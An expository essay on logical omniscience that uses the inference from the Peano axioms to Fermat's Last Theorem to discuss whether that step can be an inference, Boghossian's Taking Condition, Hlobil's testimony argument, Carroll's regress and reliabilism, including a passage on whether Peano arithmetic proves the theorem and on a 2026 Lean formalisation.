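# Logical omniscience and the step from the Peano axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem

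## The step from the Peano axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem

Logical omniscience is the condition of knowing, or believing, every logical consequence of what one knows or believes. No human is logically omniscient. People can accept axioms for generations without learning what follows from them. For example, the Peano axioms for arithmetic take up only a few lines, but Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book in the 1630s, had no correct proof until the 1990s.

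Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, use the Peano axioms and Fermat's Last Theorem to pose a puzzle. Suppose someone accepts the axioms and infers the theorem from them in a single step. The inference cannot lead from truth to falsehood, because the theorem is true. Most people would still deny that the thinker is justified in believing the conclusion, and it is doubtful whether an ordinary person could reason this way at all. Yet nobody objects when the same person infers "the match is off" in a single step from "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining". It is surprisingly hard to explain what makes the two inferences different.

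### The axioms and the theorem

The Peano axioms describe the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) using zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which takes each number to the next. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Adding zero to x gives x, and adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y. Multiplying x by zero gives zero, and multiplying x by the successor of y gives x·y + x. The final principle, induction, is that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the theory with these axioms.

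Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) states that no positive integers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2. A schoolchild can understand the statement, but it gives no indication of the kind of mathematics needed to prove it.

Wheeler (2023), in *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes how slowly mathematicians proved individual cases of the theorem. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and since x^(mk) = (x^m)^k, a solution for the exponent mk would also give one for k. So it is enough to prove the theorem for 4, which Fermat did himself, and for the odd primes. By 1993 mathematicians had covered all primes below four million, which left infinitely many. The general proof uses elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations, and a property called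 modularity, neither of which appears in the Peano axioms. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample a^p + b^p = c^p would give rise to a very unusual elliptic curve, y^2 = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p), and in 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that such a curve would not be modular. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor in closing a gap, then proved that every curve in a class that includes Frey's is modular, so no counterexample exists.

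### Entailment, derivation and inference

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Entailment is a relation between statements, and whether it holds does not depend on whether anyone can see it.

A derivation is a finite list of statements that establishes an entailment line by line. By the strict standard described in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019), the list starts with axioms or, in practice, already proven theorems, each later statement follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, and the last statement is the theorem. The list is a mathematical object, and it can exist in the sense that matters to logicians even if nobody has written it down.

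An inference is a mental act or process in which a thinker draws a conclusion from premises. It happens at a particular time, and it can be bad, since people often infer things that their premises do not entail.

The Peano axioms entailed in 1950 whatever they entail today, but no mathematician then could infer Fermat's Last Theorem from them. Someone who reads in a newspaper that Wiles proved the theorem believes it on testimony and does not infer it from the axioms. A reader who worked through the whole proof and all its background would make an enormous number of small inferences. The puzzle concerns a thinker who goes from the axioms to the theorem in one step, with neither proof nor testimony.

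### Two versions of the example

In the Peano version, the axioms are the premises and the theorem is the conclusion. The thinker ends up believing a statement about all positive integers.

Paul Boghossian gives a different version in his half of *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Timothy Williamson, 2003). A thinker starts from the premise that x, y, z and n are whole numbers and n is greater than 2, and concludes that x^n + y^n is not equal to z^n. Here x, y, z and n stand for particular numbers, so the conclusion is a single inequality, and the thinker need not have considered the theorem itself.

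The example as worded has a small flaw because it allows zero, which is a whole number. If x = 0, y = z = 2 and n = 3, the premise is true but the conclusion is false, since 0^3 + 2^3 = 2^3. Requiring positive integers fixes this. Below, "Fermat rule" means the corrected inference: from the claim that x, y, z and n are positive integers with n greater than 2, infer that x^n + y^n is not z^n.

Any single application of the Fermat rule can be checked by calculation, at least in principle. For example, 3³ + 4³ = 91, while 5³ = 125. The theorem is needed only for the claim that the rule never fails. A rule is truth-preserving if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and the Fermat rule is truth-preserving if and only if FLT is true. A thinker who follows the rule therefore relies on the full theorem without believing it or any of the steps that lead to it.

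Whether the rule is also valid depends on what "valid" means. Logicians usually count an argument as valid only if it preserves truth under every interpretation of its non-logical vocabulary, which includes the plus sign. Suppose "+" means "the larger of the two", and take x = y = z = 2 with n = 3. The premise is then true, but the inequality is false, because the larger of 8 and 8 is 8. So Boghossian's version is logically valid only if its premises include enough arithmetic to fix what the symbols mean. Boghossian uses a broader notion, on which a valid pattern is "necessarily such as to move S from truth to truths", where S is the thinker. On the usual view, truths of arithmetic hold necessarily, so the Fermat rule meets that standard without extra premises.

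*Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) proves that one cannot derive FLT for an exponential function from all the truths about addition and multiplication plus a natural set of laws for that function, most of them elementary identities. The familiar laws of exponents do not force the function to match repeated multiplication closely enough. PA avoids this problem because one can define exponentiation in it using addition and multiplication, and induction then applies to the defined operation.

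### In what sense the axioms entail the theorem

The premises of the Peano version already include the arithmetic. But the induction axiom uses the word "property", and what the axioms entail depends on what that word means.

On the second-order reading, induction covers every set of natural numbers, including sets that no formula describes. Richard Dedekind showed in the nineteenth century that the axioms then have only one model up to isomorphism, meaning that every structure that satisfies them is a copy of the natural numbers. The main idea of the proof is to consider, in any such structure, the set of members that can be reached from its zero by finitely many successor steps. This set contains zero and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains everything in the structure, which therefore looks just like 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement that is true of the natural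 numbers is then true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, which means that the axioms entail it. FLT is true of the natural numbers, so second-order PA entails FLT.

The same argument shows that second-order PA entails every arithmetical truth, including those that nobody has proved. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Second-order PA entails the conjecture if it is true and entails its negation if it is false. Calling the step from the second-order axioms to FLT valid therefore says little more than that FLT is true. The entailment also does not guarantee a derivation, since no mechanical system of rules captures all second-order entailments.

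First-order PA is weaker because it replaces the single induction axiom with a schema, which supplies one axiom for each property that a formula of the language can express. *Separating Bounded Arithmetics by Herbrand Consistency* (2010) presents the schema alongside a short list of basic axioms known as Robinson's arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that a first-order theory entails exactly the sentences that can be derived from it. He also proved that if PA is consistent, some arithmetical truths have no derivation in it. So the truth of FLT does not by itself show that first-order PA entails it. If FLT had no derivation in PA, there would be a non-standard model, a structure that satisfies all the first-order axioms but contains extra, infinitely large "numbers", and some of these would form a counterexample to Fermat's claim. Ruling out such a model requires a derivation of FLT or a proof that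 one exists.

### Whether a derivation in PA exists

Wiles did not work from the Peano axioms. In *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, McLarty (2010) distinguishes the assumptions the published proof uses "in fact" from those it uses "in principle". The first group includes assumptions made in the works Wiles cites for his steps, and the second contains only those that any proof of the theorem would need.

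Wiles's proof relies at one point on a paper by Barry Mazur, who relies in turn on general theorems of Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné, which they based on the existence of universes. A universe is a set so large that the ordinary operations of set theory, applied to its members, never lead outside it. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, do not imply that a universe exists, so the published proof appears to assume more than ZFC.

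Number theorists have long regarded the universes as a convenience. McLarty judges that the theorem needs in principle "probably nothing beyond PA, and perhaps much less than that". He adds that nobody who has studied the proof seriously doubts that routine methods could rewrite it in arithmetic of about the eighth order, a theory of numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on for several levels. In later work, which Wheeler explains, McLarty rebuilt Grothendieck's large-scale tools on a fragment of set theory with the strength of finite-order arithmetic. Neither result shows that PA can prove the theorem, because higher-order arithmetic of this kind has theorems about numbers that PA lacks.

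Angus Macintyre has a programme for adapting Wiles's proof to Peano arithmetic (PA). The real, complex and p-adic numbers in the proof are infinite objects that PA cannot describe directly, but they enter the proof as completions of the integers and rationals, which PA can describe. Macintyre proposes to replace these completions with finite approximations and argues that the central modularity result is then provable in PA. Known theorems supply suitable approximations in some places, but elsewhere the method needs numerical bounds that nobody had found when McLarty wrote.

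Opinions differ about how hard the remaining work would be. In *query about proving Fermat's last theorem in first-order PA*, a thread on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) compared the task to an engineering project in which people know roughly what to do and no obstacle is known, but the labour is immense. McLarty (2019), in the same thread, agreed that FLT is provable in PA but cautioned that "belief is not proof". He would not call the remaining work routine, since nobody could be sure how much there was. Nobody seems to have completed the programme since, and the remark in *Separating Bounded Arithmetics by Herbrand Consistency* that Wiles's proof "has been claimed" to be formalised in PA goes further than the evidence supports.

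Harvey Friedman has gone further and conjectured that exponential function arithmetic suffices. This theory is much weaker than PA. It has addition, multiplication and exponentiation but permits induction only for very simple formulas (those without quantifiers, in McLarty's definition). McLarty thinks Friedman may be right but reports that Macintyre is sceptical. The library entry *fermat_four_no_fourth* records a machine-checked proof of the case n = 4 in Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms as PA but a more restrictive logic, so the proof also works in PA. The library still labels the entry as an alpha version. It is unsurprising that PA can prove this case, since Fermat's argument for it was a form of induction.

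A complete formal derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem from some set of axioms has existed since August 2026. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its model Claude had written one in eleven days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The companion paper, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, gives its size as 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and some 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate Lean project on the theorem, compiled the code and ran a checking program on it. He reports in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that it passed. His project continues because it aims at a more modern proof and an exposition that people can explore.

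The Lean proof does not settle whether PA proves FLT. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but Lean's logic is far stronger than first-order arithmetic. In Lean one can treat the natural numbers as a completed set, show that all the axioms of PA are true of it, and conclude that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so a theorem of Lean need not be a theorem of PA. The formalisation also did not change many minds about FLT; Buzzard had already said he was 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was sound.

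The 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, including the companion paper by Taylor and Wiles, is only 129 pages long because it cites other work and skips what experts find obvious. A Lean file has to account for every step. A derivation in PA would probably be even longer, since proofs from weaker principles are normally longer. McLarty remarks that Wiles's proof counts as short in this setting.

Whether first-order Peano arithmetic (PA) proves Fermat's Last Theorem matters little for the philosophical puzzle. Readers who only need axioms that entail the theorem can use the second-order Peano axioms. Those who want a derivation that somebody has actually produced can replace Peano's axioms with Lean's axioms and rules, and the leap to the theorem looks just as unreasonable. Only the first-order version of the puzzle depends on PA proving the theorem, which the specialists cited here expect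 it does.

### The two questions

A belief is justified when the thinker has good enough standing to hold it. A lucky guess is true but unjustified. An inference can pass justification from premises to conclusion. Boghossian's example is a concertgoer who believes that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, sees from the calendar that it is the 20th, and concludes that she is playing. For the inference to pass on justification, he says, the thinker must be justified in believing the premises, and that justification must not depend on already being justified in believing the conclusion. The Fermat rule can meet both conditions, because a thinker can easily know that 3, 4 and 5 are positive integers without having any view about sums of cubes. Something further must connect the premises to the conclusion, and Boghossian used the Fermat rule to argue that truth-preservation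 alone is not enough.

The concertgoer's inference follows modus ponens, the rule of inferring q from p and "if p, then q". People normally follow this rule without relying on other rules or on beliefs about it, such as the belief that it is valid. A rule followed in this way is basic. Any reasoner needs some basic rules, because reasoning could not begin if every step needed further reasoning to support it. A thinker who infers FLT directly from the Peano axioms, or Boghossian's inequality directly from a premise about four positive integers, treats as basic a rule that everyone else would have to justify with a proof.

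A logically omniscient thinker who knew axioms that entail Fermat's Last Theorem would also know the theorem, so there would be no leap to explain. The standard formal models of knowledge describe thinkers of this kind. But number theorists in 1990 knew the Peano axioms without knowing whether the theorem was true.

The step raises two questions. The first is whether it can be an inference at all. Someone might accept the axioms and then find themselves believing the theorem, and the acceptance might even cause the belief, but it is unclear whether they would have inferred the theorem from the axioms or merely had one thought after another. The second is what would be wrong with the inference if someone could make it. It never leads from truth to falsehood, and modus ponens is acceptable even though people also follow it without proof.

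## Whether the step can be an inference at all

People often draw bad inferences. A gambler who has seen a roulette wheel land on black six times in a row may infer that red is due, and someone with a promising horoscope may infer that she will pass her exam. Their conclusions are unjustified, but nobody doubts that they inferred them. The step from the Peano axioms to FLT looks different. Someone who accepts the axioms can recite them and add "so xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no positive integer solutions when n is greater than 2", but it is hard to imagine her inferring this from the axioms in the way that the gambler infers from the run of black that red is due.

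McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, credit Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, with the observation that ordinary thinkers seem unable to infer FLT from the axioms without intermediate steps, and that this inability is more than irrationality. The word "ordinary" leaves open the possibility of an exceptional mind that needs no proof. The evidence is that readers fail when they try to imagine the inference, which is suggestive but does not prove that nobody could make it.

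In the later paper *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) makes a different claim about the same example. He writes that FLT follows from the Peano axioms, but that "it wouldn't do just to infer the one from the other". He is discussing what makes reasoning good, and he objects that the conclusion is too far from the premises. This objection makes sense only if someone could make the inference badly. If ordinary thinkers cannot make it at all, the objection applies only to unusual thinkers.

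### The Taking Condition

Boghossian explains the apparent impossibility with a general requirement on inference, which he calls the Taking Condition. To infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The premises need not support it. A gambler who expects red because he takes a run of black to make it more likely is wrong, but he satisfies the condition.

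The condition is meant to separate inference from mere association of ideas. Boghossian's example is a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". One thought regularly causes the other, but according to Boghossian he is not making an inference, because he does not think the first supports the second. Boghossian also wants to explain inference as something a person does to work out what her beliefs support, and that others can hold her responsible for doing well or badly.

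"Taking" needs a definite meaning. If "taking the premises to support the conclusion" were just another phrase for inferring the conclusion from them, the condition would be trivially true and would explain nothing. McHugh and Way understand taking as a kind of representing, in which the thinker somehow represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. Merely treating the premises as if they supported it is not enough.

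In the Peano version, the explanation is that an ordinary thinker cannot infer the theorem directly from the axioms because she cannot take them to support it. McHugh and Way report the qualification that she cannot take them to support it without relying on a proof, or on testimony that there is one. The exception for testimony is a problem because many people who could not follow a page of Wiles's proof have heard that it exists. If hearing about a proof were enough for taking the axioms to support the theorem, these people would now have what they previously lacked and should be able to infer the theorem directly, but they seem no better able to do so than before.

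### What testimony cannot supply

Ulf Hlobil has built an argument on cases of this kind, though he does not discuss FLT. His main example in *Inferring by Attaching Force* (Hlobil 2019) is a story about the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Hardy, visiting Ramanujan in hospital, remarked that his cab had the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hlobil supposes, for the sake of argument, that Ramanujan inferred this in a single step from the number of the cab, which Hardy could not have done. Even if Ramanujan told Hardy that the premise supports the conclusion, and Hardy believed him, Hlobil thinks it incredible that Hardy could then make the same inference.

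His argument against identifying taking with belief has two premises:

1. If taking is a belief, then someone who acquires that belief by testimony, and who meets every other condition for making the inference, can make it in a single step.
2. Acquiring the belief by testimony does not enable anyone to make the inference in a single step, even if she meets every other condition.

It follows that taking is not a belief. The same argument can be applied to FLT. A number theorist who accepts the Peano axioms might believe that they entail the theorem because a reliable colleague told her so. She can then easily infer the theorem by modus ponens: the axioms are true; if the axioms are true, so is the theorem; therefore the theorem is true. But this inference has an extra premise, the conditional, which she accepts on her colleague's word, and she would have to give up the conclusion if she came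 to distrust him. An inference from the axioms alone would not depend on him, and by Hlobil's reasoning she still cannot make it.

Hlobil's *We Cannot Infer by Accepting Testimony* sets three conditions for inferring merely by accepting testimony: the thinker could not have made the inference without the testimony, she does not use its content as an additional premise, and it does not help her understand the connection for herself. The number theorist who reasons by modus ponens fails the second condition, because the testimony serves as a premise. A colleague who hears an outline of Wiles's proof and suddenly sees how it works fails the third, because the outline helped him understand the connection for himself. Hlobil holds that no inference meets all three conditions. He says explicitly that such inferences are impossible, not merely unjustified.

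Hlobil also denies that this is a quirk of human psychology. Students can often follow a recipe for writing proofs by mathematical induction before they grasp why such proofs work. He says that they are not yet reasoning by induction at that stage, and that once they grasp why the proofs work, they no longer rely on the teacher's word. He cannot see what a student who reasoned by induction purely on the teacher's word would be like.

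A defender of the belief view can attack either premise. Some judgments cannot be made on testimony alone. A person who has never seen Picasso's *Guernica* may accept on testimony that it is a great painting, but in an important sense she has not made an aesthetic judgment. Perhaps a belief likewise counts as a taking only if it has the right origin. Hlobil replies that aesthetic judgments must rest on the judge's own experience, and that the only plausible experience in the case of inference is an intuition that the conclusion follows. A defender who requires this intuition is treating a taking as more than a belief.

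Hardy may also have the right belief but lack something else, such as a disposition to move from the premise to the conclusion. In reply, Hlobil imagines neuroscientists installing whatever is missing at the moment Hardy accepts Ramanujan's word. He finds it no more plausible that Hardy could then make the inference. This reply is the weakest point in the argument, because a philosopher who thinks that inference consists in the right causal connection between beliefs will say that Hardy does infer after the operation, and Hlobil has only a contrary intuition to offer in response.

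### Carroll's regress

The number theorist got from the axioms to the theorem by adding a premise that linked them. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why we cannot explain all inference in this way, by supposing that a thinker always uses as a premise the further belief that her premises support her conclusion.

The Tortoise accepts two statements: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants it to accept (Z), that the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise does not yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It grants C when Achilles asks, but still declines to accept Z because it has not yet granted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Once it grants D, it asks about the next conditional.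 Each conditional it grants becomes another premise, and however many it grants, it has not yet drawn the conclusion. To reach Z, it must at some point move from premises to conclusion without adding a premise that the move is allowed.

In his exchange with Timothy Williamson, Boghossian uses a version of this regress against a view he calls Simple Inferential Internalism. This view concerns justified inference, whereas the Taking Condition concerns all inference, good or bad. It holds that an inference passes on justification only if the thinker can know, by reflection alone, that her premises give her good reason to believe the conclusion. The view is attractive because it implies that an ordinary follower of the Fermat rule is not justified, since she cannot know by reflection that her premise supports her conclusion.

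But how could the concertgoer who infers by modus ponens that Martha Argerich is playing today know by reflection that her premises give her good reason to believe this? If she inferred it, she would be relying on the kind of reasoning that the knowledge was supposed to justify. So the knowledge would have to come from what Laurence BonJour calls rational insight, a capacity simply to see that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In his paper in Boghossian and Williamson, Boghossian doubts that anyone has explained what this capacity is, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks how it would help.

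Suppose the concertgoer knows by insight that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this to her own inference, she must reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that hers has this form, and that hers is therefore valid. According to Boghossian, she can do this justifiably only if she can already reason justifiably by modus ponens, which is the ability that needs explaining. Suppose instead that she knows by direct insight that her particular inference is valid. She must still connect this to her right to draw the conclusion. She might reason that anyone who has justified premises and knows an inference to be valid may draw its conclusion, that she has both, and that she may therefore believe that Argerich is playing, but this reasoning also requires modus ponens.

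Crispin Wright pointed out that the internalist can avoid this problem by saying that insight into an inference gives the thinker a right to believe the conclusion with no further reasoning, just as the sight of a blue sky gives her a right to believe that it is blue. Boghossian thinks this is implausible. He argues that someone who looks at dark clouds and says that it will rain has made an inference, even if she doesn't notice it, because what she sees is so different from what she concludes. He finds a similar gap between "if these premises are true, the conclusion must be" and "I am justified in believing the conclusion". He admits that this test for when a belief rests on inference is only rough, so he has not completely ruled out Wright's proposal.

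Boghossian concludes that some inferences, which he calls blind, must be able to justify a belief even though the thinker cannot know anything about them. If he is right, we cannot object to the step from the axioms to FLT on the grounds that the thinker cannot know by reflection that the axioms support the theorem. The same objection would count against the concertgoer's inference.

### Intuitions and inferential force

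Boghossian describes two regresses that the Taking Condition itself faces. In the "ingress" regress, the thinker needs a rational way of coming to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she does this by inference, that inference needs an earlier taking, and so on. In the "egress" regress, the taking has to lead her to the conclusion. If she combines "the axioms support FLT" with the axioms and infers FLT, she has made a new inference, which needs its own taking.

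If a taking is a belief, it is especially vulnerable to the ingress regress, because a belief normally needs justification. The belief view also gives the wrong result for a thinker who sees no connection between the axioms and the theorem but believes on good authority that there is one. On that view, she has the taking that the inference requires.

Perhaps taking is an intuition in the philosopher's sense, where something seems true. Intuitions can justify beliefs without needing justification themselves, so the ingress regress does not start. Boghossian now favours such a view. He distinguishes takings from beliefs and holds that a thinker can arrive at the most basic takings only by intuition, never by testimony or inference. This fits the Peano case well. If someone sees no connection between the axioms and the theorem, the theorem will not seem to them to follow, and a colleague's assurance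 cannot make it seem so. In the testimony paper, Hlobil judges that the intuition view gives the simplest explanation of why nobody can infer by accepting testimony.

The egress regress remains. Boghossian compares taking to a tennis player's standing intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. He says this intention guides the stroke without any inference. Smithies replies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, that the player hits a backhand because he also believes the ball is coming to his left. The player combines a conditional intention with a belief to reach a decision, which looks like a very quick inference. Smithies claims only that the tennis player is a poor example of non-inferential guidance, not that such guidance is impossible.

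Hlobil's paper on inferential force raises a different problem for intuitions. He starts from the principle that it is irrational, and obviously so to the thinker herself, to infer a conclusion while believing that her premises do not support it or while suspending judgment about whether they do. It would be absurd, for example, to say "my horoscope is good, so I will pass, but my horoscope is no guide to whether I will pass". His earlier paper *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* suggests that this absurdity is what makes the Taking Condition plausible. Intuitions cannot explain the absurdity, because rejecting an intuition is not absurd. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, but a person who knows the trick sensibly believes that they are equal. Similarly, a mathematician might feel strongly that a theorem follows from some axioms and reasonably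 distrust the feeling. If taking were only this feeling, she could infer the theorem while doubting the inference, and this would be no more irrational than ignoring a hunch.

A taking must therefore commit the thinker to the inference, as a belief would, and yet, like an intuition, be something she cannot get from testimony. Hlobil's solution is to model inferring on judging. Following Frege, he describes someone who judges that it is raining as attaching a force to that thought. She does not first think "it is raining" and then add the belief that this is true. To infer, on his account, is to attach a different force, inferential force, to a whole argument, premises and conclusion together. Someone who attaches it cannot also accept the premises and fail to accept the conclusion. If she believes that the argument is bad, she experiences a conflict, as she would if she judged something true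 and believed it false.

On this account, taking the axioms to support FLT is the same act as inferring FLT from them. A colleague cannot pass this act on to a reasoner, because he can only offer her statements to believe, and the act is not a belief in a statement. There is also no regress, because she does not have to take the axioms to support FLT before she infers it.

The account then no longer explains the impossibility it started from. A thinker who sees no connection between the axioms and the theorem does not attach inferential force to the argument. To say that she cannot infer the theorem because she cannot take the axioms to support it now means only that she cannot infer it because she cannot infer it. Smithies dismisses as vacuous any reading on which taking and inferring are the same thing. That is too harsh on Hlobil, who says something substantial about how inferring conflicts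 with doubt. But he leaves unclear why Ramanujan could attach inferential force to an argument when Hardy could not.

### Explaining the impossibility without takings

Wright (2012) recommends dropping the taking condition, and McHugh and Way, like Smithies, argue at length that inference requires no taking. One of their reasons is that the condition demands too much sophistication. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!". She seems to have worked out who is there, but she has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian replies that takings can be tacit. Smithies answers that a tacit taking would have to be something like a standing belief, which brings back the ingress regress.

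Smithies also argues that takings do not separate inference from association. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and these thoughts together cause him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred this. The same thoughts could also cause him, by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would not have inferred that either, even though he believes it because he believes the premise and takes the premise to support it. The conclusion must also come about in the right way, and Boghossian admits that his condition does not say what that way is.

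If these critics are right, they need another explanation of why the step to FLT seems impossible. McHugh and Way first point out that Boghossian explains one psychological impossibility by another. He says that an ordinary thinker cannot infer the theorem because she cannot take the axioms to support it, but her inability to do that needs explaining too. Perhaps there are limits to how irrational people can be, and these might rule out the inference directly, since thinkers like us would be highly irrational to follow any rule that allowed it.

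This does not yet explain why the gambler can make his inference, which is also irrational. Hlobil's principle about doubt suggests a difference. The gambler believes that a run of black makes red more likely, so his inference looks good to him. A number theorist in 1990 who wondered whether the Peano axioms entailed FLT would have had to answer that she did not know. If she had inferred the theorem anyway, she would have drawn a conclusion from premises that she admitted might not support it. Her failure would have been far more blatant than the gambler's, which explains why her step is so much harder to imagine. This does not show that the step is impossible, and Smithies counts this kind of incoherence as extreme and unusual, but not strictly impossible.

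The explanation also doesn't cover someone who accepts the axioms and has never asked whether they support the theorem. McHugh and Way are sympathetic to a weak requirement, the Negative Condition, which says that a person who infers must not take her premises *not* to support her conclusion. Someone with no view on whether they do meets this requirement.

The simplest explanation is that she lacks the disposition to infer FLT from the axioms. People who believe that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, tend to conclude that the match is off. Nobody moves from the axioms to FLT in that way. This explanation suits a claim restricted to ordinary thinkers, because which dispositions people have is a fact about their psychology. Hlobil would ask why an explanation of the proof could give her the disposition when a colleague's bare word could not. If that is only a psychological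 fact, he says, it fails to explain an impossibility that he regards as conceptual. If it is meant as a conceptual truth, it is implausible, since there is no conceptual limit on what hearing a sentence might cause. This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts his thesis about testimony, which covers every possible reasoner. But the claim about the Peano axioms covers only ordinary reasoners, so a missing disposition can explain it even if it cannot explain Hlobil's thesis.

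However, a disposition to move from one belief to another is not sufficient for inference. Smithies borrows from John Turri the case of Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted causes him, through a neural malfunction, to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games. The lettuce is not his reason for believing this about the Patriots. A similar malfunction could connect the Peano axioms to FLT, and so could more ordinary kinds of association. A student who first heard of both in the same lecture may think of one whenever she thinks of the other. If she already believes the theorem, the axioms merely remind her of it, which is how Smithies reads the most natural version of the depressive's case.

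Association poorly describes a thinker who finds the step from the axioms to the theorem obvious, though it may well be all that happens when an ordinary person seems to make that jump. Suppose she has never heard of Wiles and, whenever she considers the axioms, it strikes her that two positive cubes can never add up to a cube, and that the same holds for every higher power. If challenged, she gives the axioms as her reason, and if she came to doubt induction, she would become less sure of the theorem. Her belief depends on the axioms much as the concertgoer's belief about Argerich depends on the calendar.

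Smithies's own view allows a logically omniscient thinker to infer FLT directly from the axioms. He holds that inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of the premises and of the conclusion, and he doubts that anyone can analyse "the right kind" any further. This requirement does not limit how far apart the premises and conclusion may be. Even an ordinary thinker could therefore, in principle, make the same inference, though it would be unjustified and very strange. The inference would seem impossible only because people's beliefs rarely, if ever, depend on each other in that way.

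Defenders of the Taking Condition also have to count the thinker who finds the step obvious as inferring. She believes that the axioms support the theorem, it seems to her that they do, and she can attach inferential force to the argument. The limits on irrationality that McHugh and Way propose do not obviously exclude her either, since she has no doubts about the step and so is not ignoring any.

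It is harder to say what she does wrong. In his later paper, Boghossian requires a good reasoner to have "some appreciation that the conclusion does indeed follow", and an intuition that backs up her taking the premises to support the conclusion. She has an intuition, and the axioms do entail the theorem. She may not be able to explain why they do, but most people who reason by modus ponens could not give much of an explanation for their step either.

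## The objection to reliabilism

The thinker who finds the step from the axioms to FLT obvious will never go wrong by taking it. Reliabilists think a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, and the believer need not know anything about the process. So on their view, her belief in the theorem seems to be justified. Boghossian thinks it plainly is not, and he concludes that reliabilism is false.

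### Process reliabilism and conditional reliability

Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) set out the best-known version of the theory, process reliabilism. Goldman wanted to say what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "good grounds", which already assume some idea of justification. He rejected the proposal that a belief is justified if it cannot be false. Mathematical truths hold necessarily, so a belief in one cannot be false. But if a man called Nelson comes to believe a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning, his belief is unjustified. It could still be unjustified even if the truth followed from other things he justifiably believed, since he might believe it for unrelated reasons.

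According to Goldman, whether a belief is justified depends on what causes it. Wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. The process need not be perfect, and Goldman thinks the ordinary idea of justification is too vague to specify exactly how reliable it must be.

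Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even the best reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. A traveller who works out her arrival time correctly from an out-of-date timetable will get it wrong, but her arithmetic is not to blame. Goldman therefore asks of reasoning only that it be conditionally reliable, which means that a sufficient proportion of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. His basic theory has two principles:

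1. A belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as perception.
2. A belief is justified if it results immediately from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, and those beliefs are themselves justified.

The concertgoer's belief that Argerich is playing satisfies the second principle. She justifiably believes her two premises, and modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. She does not have to know this about modus ponens. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes this as a sharp break with an older tradition, in which a thinker can tell by reflection alone whether her beliefs are justified.

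### Boghossian's counterexample

In his half of Boghossian and Williamson, published in the 2003 supplementary volume of the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, Boghossian argues against a view he calls Simple Inferential Externalism. On this view, a deductive inference passes on justification exactly when its premises are justified, their justification does not depend on the conclusion, and the pattern of inference is valid. The first two conditions are the ones he set for the concertgoer.

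In *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, Schechter gives an example in which the Fermat rule meets all three conditions. A thinker notes that 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive integers and that 5 is greater than 2. She concludes that 13⁵ + 16⁵ is not 17⁵. She justifiably believes the premise without relying on any view about fifth powers, and the pattern of inference cannot fail. Yet it seems absurd to call her belief in the conclusion justified. The two sides, 1,419,869 and 1,419,857, differ by only 12, and she has done nothing that would show her that they differ at all.

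Boghossian says the conclusion would be unjustified whether or not the thinker knew of Wiles's proof or had checked the inequality. This is too strong if it means that a thinker who has done the calculation is still unjustified in believing the result. But her justification comes from the calculation, and the Fermat rule adds nothing to it. Boghossian asks which facts about an inference enable it to pass on justification, and his example shows that validity is not enough, even with the other two conditions. He leaves open whether validity is necessary.

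Simple Inferential Externalism is stricter than Goldman's second principle, which allows some failures. If a rule that never fails can still leave a belief unjustified, then conditional reliability seems insufficient too.

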